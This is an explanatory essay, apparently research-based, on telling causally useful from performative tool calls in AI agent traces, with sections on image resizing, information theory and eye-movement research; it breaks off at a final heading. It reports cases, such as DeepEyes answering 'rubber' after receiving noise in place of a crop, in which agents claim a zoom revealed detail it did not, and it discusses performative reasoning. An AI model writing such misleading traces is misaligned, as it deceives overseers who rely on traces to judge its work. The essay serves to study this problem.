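# Telling causally useful tool calls from performative ones in agent traces

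## What makes a tool call useful, and what makes it performative?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate while it works on a task. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The request is a tool call, and the result is its return (usually called an "observation" in research papers). The tool might be a search engine, a Python interpreter, or a small routine that crops an image. An agent trace is the full record of one run: the model's written reasoning, tool calls, returns, and final answer.

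People read traces to learn how an agent arrived at its answer. A tool can run and return a result without the result affecting that answer, so a tool call is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems stronger than a sentence of reasoning because something outside the model actually happened. Calls that affected the answer are hard to tell from calls that didn't, because both can leave the same text in the trace.

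In an invented example, someone gives an agent a large photograph of a busy street and asks for the number plate of a white van near the far end. The agent writes that the plate is small and that it will look more closely. It then makes a crop-and-zoom call, in which it specifies a rectangle of the image and gets that rectangle back as a new, usually enlarged, image. After receiving the crop, the agent writes that the plate is now legible and gives the correct number.

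At least four explanations fit this trace. In the first, the plate was illegible in the full photograph, so any answer would have been a guess, and the crop made the characters readable. In the second, the model could already read the plate in the full photograph. The crop only enlarged it, and the model gave the same number it would have given without the crop.

In the third history, the crop missed the plate and shows a shop window. The model answered from its first look but wrote that the zoom had made the plate legible. The text of this trace is the same as in the others, but anyone who opens the returned image will see the shop window. In the fourth, the model was undecided between two readings, and making the call led it to choose the right one, but a picture of anything at all would have had the same effect.

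Real agents have produced traces much like the third history. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked an agent called DeepEyes what a glove in a photograph was made of. DeepEyes wrote that rubber was a common material for such gloves and that it would zoom in to confirm. The researchers sent back random coloured pixels instead of the crop, but DeepEyes described the glove's smooth, pliable texture and answered "rubber" without mentioning the noise. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example that also involves a glove, in a street-food picture. The agent wrote Python code that only reloaded and displayed the original image, without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered. A model without tools answered the same question correctly on its first try.

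### Needed and used

Two comparisons separate the four histories. A call is *needed* when making it gives a better answer than answering immediately from the same point in the trace. A call is *used* when its actual return gives a better answer than an uninformative substitute return, such as a random crop, noise, a blank image or placeholder text. Both comparisons involve a run that never took place, so the trace alone doesn't contain their results.

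| | Used: the real crop beats an uninformative one | Not used: an uninformative crop does as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed:** calling beats answering at once | Causally useful (the zoom revealed the plate) | Performative (the act of calling helped, the pixels did not) |
| **Not needed:** answering at once does as well | Redundant (the model could already read the plate) | Performative (the crop showed the wrong place) |

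A *causally useful* call is both needed and used. A *performative* call returns content that makes no difference to the answer, although the trace reads as if it does. Every call in the right-hand column is performative. A *redundant* call returns informative content that the model did not need.

The second history counts as "used", even though the model could read the plate all along, because the comparison is with an uninformative crop, not with no crop. Seeing a shop window instead of the expected number plate could well make the model doubt a correct reading, whereas the real crop does not. If the shop window would not have affected the reading either, the call belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.

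In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a real call for each of the four cells, all made by the same vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). They scored the model's preference for the correct answer from 0 to 1 in three situations: without the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the call with random patches of the same photograph in place of the crop.

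| Call | Answering at once | Random patches | Real crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and used | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Needed, not used | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Used, not needed | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The first call was for a question about whether a shopping cart was to the left or right of a dog. The model favoured the wrong answer until it received the crop. The second row is an example of the fourth history, where the call raised the score by 0.23 but random patches would have raised it by 0.30. In the third row, the question was about the colour of a shovel. The model was already confident and correct, and the real crop didn't change its answer, but irrelevant patches would have made the answer worse.

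In the last row, the model had the right answer about a man in green shorts on a boat, then zoomed in on a part of the boat where he was not visible and reasoned its way to the wrong answer. The crop clearly had an effect, and it counts as "not used" only because "used" is defined as used to good effect. The bottom right-hand cell therefore includes both harmful calls and calls that had no effect, and only those with no effect are performative.

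Researchers do not yet agree on terms. Peng and colleagues use "performative" only for calls that were needed but not used. They call redundant calls "unnecessary" and calls that were neither needed nor used "waste". Wang and colleagues use "calling without looking" for calls that return an image that has no effect on the answer.

### Three routes to an answer

Why should a call help at all if its return does not? Wang and colleagues answer with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first helps to determine the second. Write I for the image, Q for the question, T for the text of the call, O for the return and Y for the answer. A run with one call then has three steps:

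- T = f(I, Q): the model writes a call after seeing the image and question.
- O = g(I, T): the tool cuts the requested rectangle out of the image.
- Y = f(I, Q, T, O): the model answers with all of this in front of it.

The answer, Y, depends on the image, the question, the text of the call and the crop the tool returns. The image and question can therefore affect Y by three routes. The first is direct, as when a model reads the plate off the full photograph. In the second, the call selects a rectangle, the tool returns that crop, and the crop informs the answer. In the third, the text of the call affects the answer without the crop's pixels playing any part. With several calls, these routes repeat for each call, and a crop can also affect the answer by changing where the model looks next.

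In the third route, the text of the call itself affects the answer. To request a crop of the shopping cart, the model has to write down coordinates, and these may already contain much of the answer to a question about left and right. Or announcing a closer look may make the model commit to the guess it already had. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that wrote the calls as usual but never received the returned pixels. Much of the gain usually credited to visual tools survived, and models that received the real images did better by at most about one percentage point on individual test sets. This is good evidence that the text route exists and can account for much of the gain, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because a model trained without the pixels may rely on its own text more than one that always received them.

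Researchers find out which route carried an answer by *intervening*, which means setting one of the quantities by hand so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Replacing the crop of the plate with a random crop is an intervention on O. The photograph, the question and the text of the call stay the same, so if the answer gets worse, losing the real crop caused the drop.

Comparing the runs in which a model happened to zoom with those in which it did not would be misleading, though easier, because the model might zoom mainly when the plate is tiny and hard to read. Its runs with zooms would then be less accurate than its runs without them, even if every zoom helped.

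Each definition has a matching intervention. Removing the call tests whether it was needed, because this blocks any effect through either the return or the text. Swapping the return tests whether the return was used, because this blocks only its effect and leaves the text in place. The scores above can therefore be split into two parts. In the cart example, the call was worth 0.85 − 0.29 = 0.56. Of this, 0.08 would have come from making the call and receiving random patches, and the other 0.48 came from what the real crop showed. For the second call, calling and receiving random patches would have added 0.30, but what the real crop showed lowered the score by 0.07, leaving a gain of 0.23.

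### Where zooming agents come from

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which gave a mass public models that could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning, without a separate specialised model. OpenAI's announcement, *Thinking with images* (2025), gave the practice its usual name and listed "redundant or unnecessary tool calls" among the limitations. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the practice with the older one of thinking *about* images, in which a model encodes the picture once and then reasons only in words. OpenAI has since deprecated both models. Most experiments on whether calls matter use smaller open models, because some tests require access to the model's internal probabilities.

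Many of these open models learned to zoom through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. The model makes sixteen attempts at each question, a second language model judges the answers, and each attempt is weighted by how far its reward lies from the group's average. Suppose twelve of sixteen attempts at the van question end with the right number. Each correct attempt gets a weight of about +0.6 and each failure about −1.7 (the distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation). All four histories end with the right number, so they all get the same +0.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that performative calls come from this kind of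 training, but they ran no training experiment to test that hypothesis.

Three test sets recur in this research. The oldest, from Wu and Xie's *V\** (2023), has 191 photographs, averaging 2246 by 1582 pixels, with questions about the colour or material of a small object or the relative position of two. Humans got 98.95% right and OpenAI's GPT-4V got 54.97%. By April 2025 o3 had reached 95.7%. The same paper introduced an early zooming system that first checked whether its initial view was enough to answer and searched only if it was not. In most later agents, that decision is part of the text the model writes. HR-Bench, from Wang, Ding and colleagues' *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024), has 200 questions on 8K images, plus a 4K version cropped from them. Each question is asked several times with the answer options in rotated order, so a model can't score better by favouring option A. Humans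 scored 87% and the best model of 2024 scored 63%.

On both sets the model picks from a short list of options, and random guessing scores 36% on V*. A correct answer after a zoom is therefore weak evidence that the zoom helped. VisualProbe, which Lai and colleagues built for Mini-o3, requires free-form answers instead. It has roughly 500 test questions at three levels of difficulty, involving small targets among many distracting objects. *LogT* (November 2026) reported results on all three sets.

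Leading models now exceed 90% on several established benchmarks, so zooming may not improve scores much there, but it can help a lot elsewhere. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions about details too small to make out at a glance. None of the nine models tested reached 20% without a crop tool. With the tool, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 56%.

### Reading traces and paying for calls

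Someone who reads traces as evidence needs to establish whether the agent used the result of the call. The number is right in all four histories, but which one took place matters for the next photograph. Suppose the next plate is too small to read at first look. The agent from the first history will zoom in and read it, while the agent from the third will zoom in, give its first impression, and write the same sentence about the plate now being legible. A supervisor who trusted the first trace because it contained an inspection has no reason to trust the second, and can't tell from the wording whether the agent used what the zoom showed.

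The same worry arose earlier about written reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use "performative" for a model that is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. They could decode the final answer from the model's internal activity well before a monitor reading the text could identify it, especially on easy recall questions. On hard questions the reasoning looked more genuine. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept their answers after researchers edited the reasoning that supposedly led to them. With a tool call, the crop proves only that the tool delivered it, not that the model used it. It is still more tempting as evidence than written reasoning, because anyone can open it.

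Someone who pays for tool calls cares first about whether they were needed. Every call adds generated text and waiting time, and every returned image takes up room in the model's limited input. Lai and colleagues had to cut the maximum image size from about 12 million pixels to 2 million to fit enough calls in. Peng and colleagues measured 2.5 calls and 7.3 seconds per question for Mini-o3 on V*, and 3.6 calls and 23 seconds for another agent, PyVision-RL, on the 8K version of HR-Bench. Much of this may be wasted, since only 10% to 12% of the calls they audited in a partly trained model were both needed and used.

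A single call can serve one of these interests and not the other. A call that was needed but not used is worth making, because the answer would be worse without it, but it is no evidence that the agent looked. In that case it makes sense to keep the text of the call and skip the image, which is the saving Shao and colleagues aim for. A redundant call wastes money on the question at hand. Peng and colleagues, whose training method penalizes such confirming looks, did not test whether they protect an agent on unfamiliar images.

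## What can a zoom show a model that its first look did not?

A zoom is most clearly needed when the first look left something out. How much it leaves out depends on the *vision encoder*, the part of a vision-language model that turns an image into input for the language model, and on the service that passes images to the encoder, often after shrinking them. Both follow fixed rules, so anyone who knows the photograph's size can estimate how large the number plate was when it reached the model.

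### From pixels to tokens

Software first resizes the image if it exceeds a limit on its longest side, its number of pixels, or the number of tokens it will become. Tokens are the units of input to a language model; in text, each is a word or part of one. The encoder then cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A stack of layers passes information between patches, so each patch's numbers also depend on its surroundings. A final step merges each group of neighbouring patches into one visual token, and the language model receives these tokens in place of the picture.

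The open model Qwen3-VL merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Each patch is 16 pixels wide, so a token covers 32 × 32 pixels. An image of 896 × 896 pixels therefore becomes 784 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the previous version, whose tokens covered 28 × 28 pixels (*VTCBench*, 2025).

Older encoders accepted only one image size. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, took 336 by 336 pixels, and *CropVLM* (Carvalho, Dias and Martins, 2025) reports that it struggles with small text. Google's open model Gemma 3 takes 896 by 896. Its encoder cuts this square into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 896, a letter 20 pixels wide becomes less than 5 pixels wide.

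Native-resolution encoders accept images of varying size and produce more tokens for larger ones. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the Qwen series switched to this design with its second version, Qwen2-VL; the first version took images at a fixed 448 by 448 pixels. Large images still require a lot of computation, because comparing every patch with every other takes work that grows with the square of the number of patches. To reduce that work, Qwen2.5-VL makes the full comparison in only four layers and limits the others to windows of at most 112 by 112 pixels, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Developers who sell access to a model usually reduce computation by capping image size.

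### Current limits

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Vision* limits images for Claude 4.7 and later models to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, with each token covering 28 by 28 pixels. For older models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The token limit determines the final size of nearly all photographs, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. For example, a scanned page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the older models' side limit but needs 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307.

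For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measures images in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The default setting keeps the image at full size (up to 65,535 pixels a side), and the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches. Google's *Media resolution* lists limits of 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4, with 1,120 as the default, but does not give the number of pixels per token.

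Qwen3-VL takes images at their native resolution. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, report that the released software shrinks an image only if it needs more than 16,384 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. They also checked all these rules against the token counts that the services reported, and the predictions matched for every test image that the services accepted. Their results for a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels show how much the settings differ:

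| Service and setting | Photograph as received | A 20-pixel letter becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, newer models | 2,212 × 1,659 | 11 pixels |
| Claude, older limits | 1,270 × 952 | 6.4 pixels |
| Gemini, default | about 2,300 wide | about 11.5 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 20 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 | 9 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4,000 × 3,008 | 20 pixels |

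The letter heights follow from the image sizes. Vohra and Xu had to infer the width for Gemini from the size of text that the model could read, so the Gemini row is an estimate.

### The number plate, worked through

Suppose the street photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the letters on the van's plate are 20 pixels high, and the software shrinks the image to 1,500 pixels on its long side. That is a round number but a realistic one, since Mini-o3's limit of 2 million pixels would shrink the same photograph to a width of about 1,630. Every length is multiplied by 1,500 / 4,000 = 0.375:

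- The photograph becomes 1,500 by 1,125 pixels.
- A letter becomes 20 × 0.375 = 7.5 pixels high.
- A token of 28 by 28 pixels covers 28 / 0.375 ≈ 75 original pixels in each direction.

A plate with letters of that height might be 130 pixels wide in the original image, so all its characters fit in a strip less than two tokens wide.

The agent then asks for the 400 by 300 pixels around the plate. In the reduced image, this region has 150 × 112.5 = 16,875 pixels and takes up about 22 tokens. Cropped from the original file, it has 120,000 pixels, about seven times as many, and takes up 15 × 11 = 165 tokens. The letters are 20 pixels high again. If the tool also enlarges the crop to 1,500 by 1,125 pixels, the letters become 75 pixels high and the token count rises to 2,214, but the enlargement only fills in values between the original 120,000 pixels.

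A tool could instead crop the region from the reduced image and enlarge it tenfold. The letters would again be 75 pixels high and the crop would again take up 2,214 tokens, but the whole crop would be made from only 16,875 pixels. The two calls can have identical text, and the images they return have the same dimensions and differ only in that the second is blurrier.

Vohra and Xu's tool crops the original image, but the one described in *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) crops a resized working copy, which the paper's main comparison limited to 4,096 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. At that limit, the street photograph would shrink to about 59% of its original width, and no later crop could recover the lost detail.

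Resizing can also cause a tool to crop the wrong part of an image. Claude gives coordinates in the resized image. A plate at (1,200, 450) in the reduced photograph is at (3,200, 1,200) in the original, so a tool that doesn't convert the coordinates will crop a region 2,000 pixels too far left. The crop of a shop window in the third history could come from a mistake like this, in which case the model gave the right coordinates and the error was in the software around it.

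### New pixels and old pixels

Information theory makes the difference between the two crops exact. Write X for the reduced image and Y for the number on the plate. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has X. Their difference is the *mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). The *data-processing inequality* limits what any further computation t can do with X:

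I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Cropping and enlarging the reduced image X is a computation of this kind, so the crop t(X) contains no more information about the plate Y than X does. Having both images doesn't help either, because the crop is computed from X alone: I(X, t(X); Y) = I(X; Y).

A crop from the original file isn't computed from X, so it can add information that X lacks. But it can't show detail the camera didn't record, so if the plate is a grey smear in the original photograph, zooming in won't make it readable.

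Yet zooming into the reduced image can still help, because Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal reader with a limited set of readers, V. For each reader they take the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. The lowest average that any reader in V can achieve from X is H_V(Y|X), and the usable information is

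I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ stands for no input at all. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains everything that the plain text does, since unlimited computation would break the code, but a person learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Decryption creates usable information without adding any of Shannon's.

Enlarging a crop can work in the same way. Suppose the only uncertainty about the plate is whether its last character is an 8 or a B, and both are equally likely, so H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit. If the best reader in V gives the right character a probability of 0.6 from the reduced image, the remaining uncertainty is log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits and the usable information is 0.26 bits. If enlarging the same pixels raises the probability to 0.95, the usable information rises to 0.93 bits. The reduced image already contained at least 0.93 bits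 of Shannon information.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is over wording, since the inequality holds for Shannon information but need not hold for usable information. A more practical problem is that Xu and colleagues' definition requires a reader to be able to ignore its input, so usable information can never be negative. A deployed model isn't guaranteed to have that ability. In the earlier example of the man in green shorts, zooming into the wrong part of the boat left the model worse off than not zooming.

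### What more tokens can do

Zhan and colleagues enlarged whole images, which adds no new information, to test whether a model does better when it sees the same content at a larger size. One photograph shows a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes covered two tokens and the model counted three stripes. When the whole photograph was enlarged fourfold, they covered eight tokens and the model counted four. It also counted four when given an enlarged crop. On five test sets that depend on fine detail, a model that looked once at a fourfold enlargement did at least as well as an agent that zoomed.

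Another of their experiments shows that the image encoder's output tokens can contain information the language model fails to extract. They drew rows of small shapes across a strip ten tokens wide and asked for the number of shapes. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output tokens gave the right count every time. The language model was right in at least 93% of cases when there were fewer shapes than tokens, in 27% with ten shapes, and never with more than ten. Enlarging the strip would give each shape more tokens.

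Zhan and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the image from the tokens with a linear decoder, a simple weighted sum. It failed for patterns that repeat more often than about once every 42 pixels. This limit is a poor guide to what the model can read. It would make letters 7.5 pixels high unreadable, but Vohra and Xu found that a model from the same Qwen3.8 family could read letters 5.4 pixels high on a small image. The full model must therefore be using detail that a linear decoder misses.

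Enlargement helps on some tests and hurts on others. When Zhan and colleagues chose a scale to suit each image, the average score over 29 test sets rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, one Qwen model improved from 47% to 71%, but on WorldVQA, a test of world knowledge, Kimi-K3 lost almost 8 points. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 lost 4.4 points on recognising typography after the images doubled in size. The model's accuracy on font size fell to chance, which makes sense, because enlargement changes how big the type looks.

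Another drawback of returning a crop on its own is that the encoder numbers its tokens from the crop's own top-left corner, so the model has to work out where the crop belongs in the scene. In a street with three white vans, for example, a legible plate is no use if the model can't match it to the right van. Zhan and colleagues measured how often a model could match a zoomed crop to its place in the first view. It succeeded in 40% to 48% of cases with the crop alone, and in 72% when the tool also returned the full image with the location marked, though they used only 50 images.

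### When zooming stops paying

If zooming mainly makes up for a shrunken first look, it should help less as that look gets sharper. Carvalho and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They trained a small model to pick one region for each question, then gave a second model both the full image and the crop. The second model's weights stayed the same, so any gain came from the added crop.

| Answering model | Input size in pixels | Accuracy without crop | With crop | Gain |
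|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 512 | 28.5 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| SmolVLM | 1,024 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 6.3 |
| SmolVLM | 2,048 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 448 | 56.4 | 67.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1,792 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 0.3 |

The SmolVLM rows are averages over four tests of reading text in images, and the Qwen rows also include V* and the two versions of HR-Bench. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL nearly disappears at 1,792 pixels, where the first look has sixteen times as many pixels as at 448.

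A crop can still restore detail at an input size of 1,792 pixels, because an 8K photograph, 7,680 pixels wide, loses more than three-quarters of its width when shrunk to that size. On the 8K test, crops raised accuracy from 44.5% to 60.8% at the smaller input size, but at 1,792 pixels they lowered it slightly, from 63.9% to 63.3%. The cropping model had trained on different kinds of photographs, so it may often have picked the wrong region. The average of 0.3 points may therefore combine unnecessary crops with crops of the wrong region.

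Training can also remove the need for a zoom. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) had strong "teacher" models write questions about small crops and answer them from the crops, and kept only the questions on which the teachers largely agreed. They then trained a smaller model on these questions using the full image, with a box drawn around the relevant region. At test time, the smaller model had to find the detail in one look at the full image, without a box or a zoom tool.

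Wei and colleagues measured the effect of cropping on ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions that each come with the relevant crop. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.9% correctly from the full image and 63.1% from the crop, a gap of 25 points. After training on 74,000 examples, it answered 58.1% correctly from the full image and 73.4% from the crop, a gap of 15 points. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, since the same procedure produced both the training questions and the test. On V*, which other researchers built, the trained model scored 91.1% in a single look, while the original model scored 86.4% without a zoom tool and 90.1% with one.

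The paper concludes that tools matter most when they bring in information the model couldn't have predicted, as a web search does. It groups zooming with rotating and flipping, as actions that only make existing evidence easier to use, but makes an exception for images that the software has shrunk. The exception doesn't apply to the paper's own training, which kept images at full size, but many commercial services do shrink them. Whether a model needs to zoom can depend on its training as well as the photograph. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B can do without some crops that the original version needs.

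### The smallest readable detail

Vohra and Xu measured the limit for seven current models, using images that each showed a random five-character code in black on a white label, against a plain grey background. A red ring marked the label so the model didn't have to search for it. The letters were 4 to 128 pixels high, and the backgrounds were 1,024 to 8,000 pixels wide. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read half the codes without error.

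| Model and setting | 1,024 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limits | 4.3 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" (same as default) | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

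Shrinking explains much of the rise from left to right. Claude's newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones on the two largest backgrounds, so the smallest readable letter should be 1.74 times as tall under the older limits. On the largest background, the measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. Qwen is an exception, because its software left the three smaller of Vohra and Xu's four backgrounds at full size, yet its smallest readable letter still grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. Small text was therefore harder for Qwen to read in a larger picture even without shrinking.

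These figures change the verdict on the number plate. Its letters are 20 pixels high in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, well above every value in the middle column. When the photograph is reduced to 1,500 pixels wide, the letters are 7.5 pixels high, still larger than those that all seven models could read on the smallest background. If the plate is sharp and faces the camera, a current model can probably read it at first look, which makes the zoom redundant. Letters half as high would shrink to under 4 pixels, and the model would need the crop. Blur, glare, an odd angle or heavy compression raise the minimum readable size, so the values in the table are best cases.

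When letters were less than half the readable height, no model read any code correctly, and the models rarely claimed they could. They made such false claims more often on real photographs. When the detail was lost, Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43% to 48% of the time and Claude models 5% to 9%. A confident first answer from a Gemini model is therefore poor evidence that the target was visible.

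### Checking a zoom against the limit

Anyone with the original image and the trace can check whether the target was below the resolution limit before the call:

1. Find the size of the image that the model received, from the service's rules or the settings of the software that ran the agent. Divide its width by the width of the original to get the scale.
2. Open the original and measure the target in pixels. For text, use the height of a capital letter.
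3. Multiply that height by the scale. For clean printed text, a result under about 4 pixels means that the first look was almost certainly too coarse, and more than about 10 means that shrinking alone didn't hide the text. Results in between depend on the model and the quality of the picture.
4. Check whether the tool cut the crop from the original file or from the reduced copy, and whether the crop contains the target.

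Suppose the plate's letters are 8 pixels high in the 4,000-pixel photograph. Under Claude's older limits, they reach the model 2.5 pixels high. If the agent gives the whole number correctly after a crop from the original, the crop is by far the most likely source, because a correct guess at a full plate number is very unlikely. If the tool cropped the reduced copy instead, the letters were already illegible before the call, and a correct number must have come from another source, such as a second sign on the van. With GPT-6.1 Sol's default setting, the letters reach the model at their full 8 pixels, which it can read if they are clean, so the same trace is much weaker evidence that the zoom was needed.

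The check is more reliable when the target falls below the limit than when it falls above. Vohra and Xu automated a version that assumed every photograph contained a detail 16 pixels high and zoomed only if the service would make that detail unreadable. For Claude and Gemini, it missed most of the accuracy gained by always cutting the photograph into tiles. Assuming one size for every target may partly explain this, but the striped shoe and Qwen's results on unshrunk images suggest that a model can also need a closer look to use a detail even when it has received every pixel of it.

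## What does research on eye movements say about when a look is worth taking?

Human vision is limited in much the same way as that of a model that receives a shrunken photograph. Only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, sees fine detail, and vision gets coarser with distance from it. To read the number plate on a distant van, a person has to point the fovea at it. The eyes jump to a new spot about three times a second. These jumps are called saccades, and the pauses between them are called fixations. To find out whether people look in good places, researchers first had to define exactly what a look is worth.

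Engineers faced the same question when they gave robots movable cameras. In 1988 the computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy argued that machine perception should be active, meaning that what a system measures next should depend on how it has interpreted the data so far. Bajcsy described the control strategy as a search for steps that minimize a loss while seeking the most information. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) later defined an active perceiver as an agent that "knows why it wishes to sense" and then chooses what to perceive, and how, when and where. This definition excludes a fixed control loop, so an agent that zooms into every photograph out of habit would not qualify, even if its trace looks careful.

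### Bits and points

There are two standard ways to put a number on a look before taking it. The first measures how much uncertainty the look should remove. Write C for the unknown answer, x for the place to look and z for what the look shows. The *expected information gain* is

EIG(x) = H(C) − E_z[H(C | z, x)]

The expected reduction in entropy from a look is the current entropy minus the average entropy that would remain afterward, with each possible result weighted by its probability. This is the mutual information between the answer and the result. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure for experiments in 1956.

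The second comes from decision theory, where Ronald Howard set it out in 1966. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision. If every correct answer is worth the same and every wrong answer is worth nothing, it equals the expected rise in accuracy:

VOI(x) = E_z[max P(C | z, x)] − max P(C)

Here "max" picks out the probability of the likeliest answer. Anyone who pays for looks then subtracts the cost.

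Suppose the last character on the plate is either an 8 or a B, and the viewer thinks 8 is more likely. The table gives the value of two possible looks, one that always shows the right character and one that shows it 90% of the time, whether it is an 8 or a B.

| Confidence in the 8 | Look that settles the matter | Look that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 bits, 40 points | 0.51 bits, 30 points |
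| 95% | 0.29 bits, 5 points | 0.12 bits, 0 points |

If a look removes all uncertainty, the information gain in bits equals the current entropy, and the accuracy gain equals the current chance of error. When confidence before the look is 95% instead of 60%, the information gain is smaller by a factor of a little over three, and the accuracy gain is smaller by a factor of eight. Someone willing to give up 3 points of accuracy to save a call should make this call only when confidence is below 97%.

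The zero in the last cell shows how far the two measures can come apart. At 95% confidence, the less reliable look would show a B in 14% of cases. Even then the probability of an 8 would only fall to 68%, so 8 would remain the best answer. The look reduces uncertainty on average but can't change the decision. With two possible answers and a look that is equally reliable for both, accuracy rises only if the look is more reliable than the viewer's present confidence. (A check that merely confirms an answer may still be worth something to a person who has to rely on it.)

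Both measures apply before a look is taken, whereas a call is judged "needed" or not by its result. At 60% confidence, the decisive look shows the expected 8 six times out of ten and doesn't change the answer. It is still worth 40 points on average because it corrects the answer the other four times. So a few zooms that only confirm the answer don't prove that an agent zooms too often.

### The ideal searcher

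The best-known test of how well people choose where to look compares them with a mathematical searcher that makes the best possible use of the same eyes. Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, hid a small striped patch at one of 85 places in a disc of visual noise with the same spatial statistics as natural scenes. The disc was 15 degrees across, about the width of a hand at arm's length. Before the search, they measured how reliably each observer could detect the patch at 25 places while looking steadily at the centre.

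The ideal searcher has this map of visibility and works as follows:

1. It takes in evidence from all 85 places at once and gives more weight to places where the patch would be easier to see from the current fixation.
2. It updates the probability that the patch is at each place.
3. If the highest probability passes a threshold, it stops and reports that place.
4. Otherwise it chooses the next fixation and starts again.

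The rule for the fourth step is to pick the fixation k that gives the largest value of

Σ_i p_i · P(correct | patch at i, gaze at k)

where p_i is the present probability that the patch is at place i. The goal is to name the right place after the move, so this rule is closer to Howard's measure than to Lindley's.

Under this rule, the searcher sometimes does best to look between several promising places and check them together, rather than look directly at the most likely one. Occasionally the best move is a long jump to an unlikely region, because ruling that region out raises the probabilities elsewhere the most.

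Najemnik and Geisler were themselves two of the observers. Across two levels of noise and six levels of visibility, they needed nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher. A third observer, who didn't know the purpose of the study, performed similarly. They all did this even though people are poor at combining what they see across fixations. Perfect memory mattered little in the simulations, because a rough record of where the eyes had already been was enough.

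People also did far better than a simulated searcher that chose places at random, even one that never chose the same place twice. However, a simulated searcher that always looked at the most likely place was only 0.5 to 2 fixations slower than the ideal. A low number of fixations is therefore weak evidence that someone is calculating the value of each look. Najemnik and Geisler also argued against this simple rule because it spreads fixations over the disc in a different pattern from people's.

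Geisler's later work makes the simple-rule explanation more plausible, at least within a fixation. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, showed people displays too briefly for them to move their eyes. Simple fixed rules for locating the target came close to the best possible performance.

### Uncertain places and informative places

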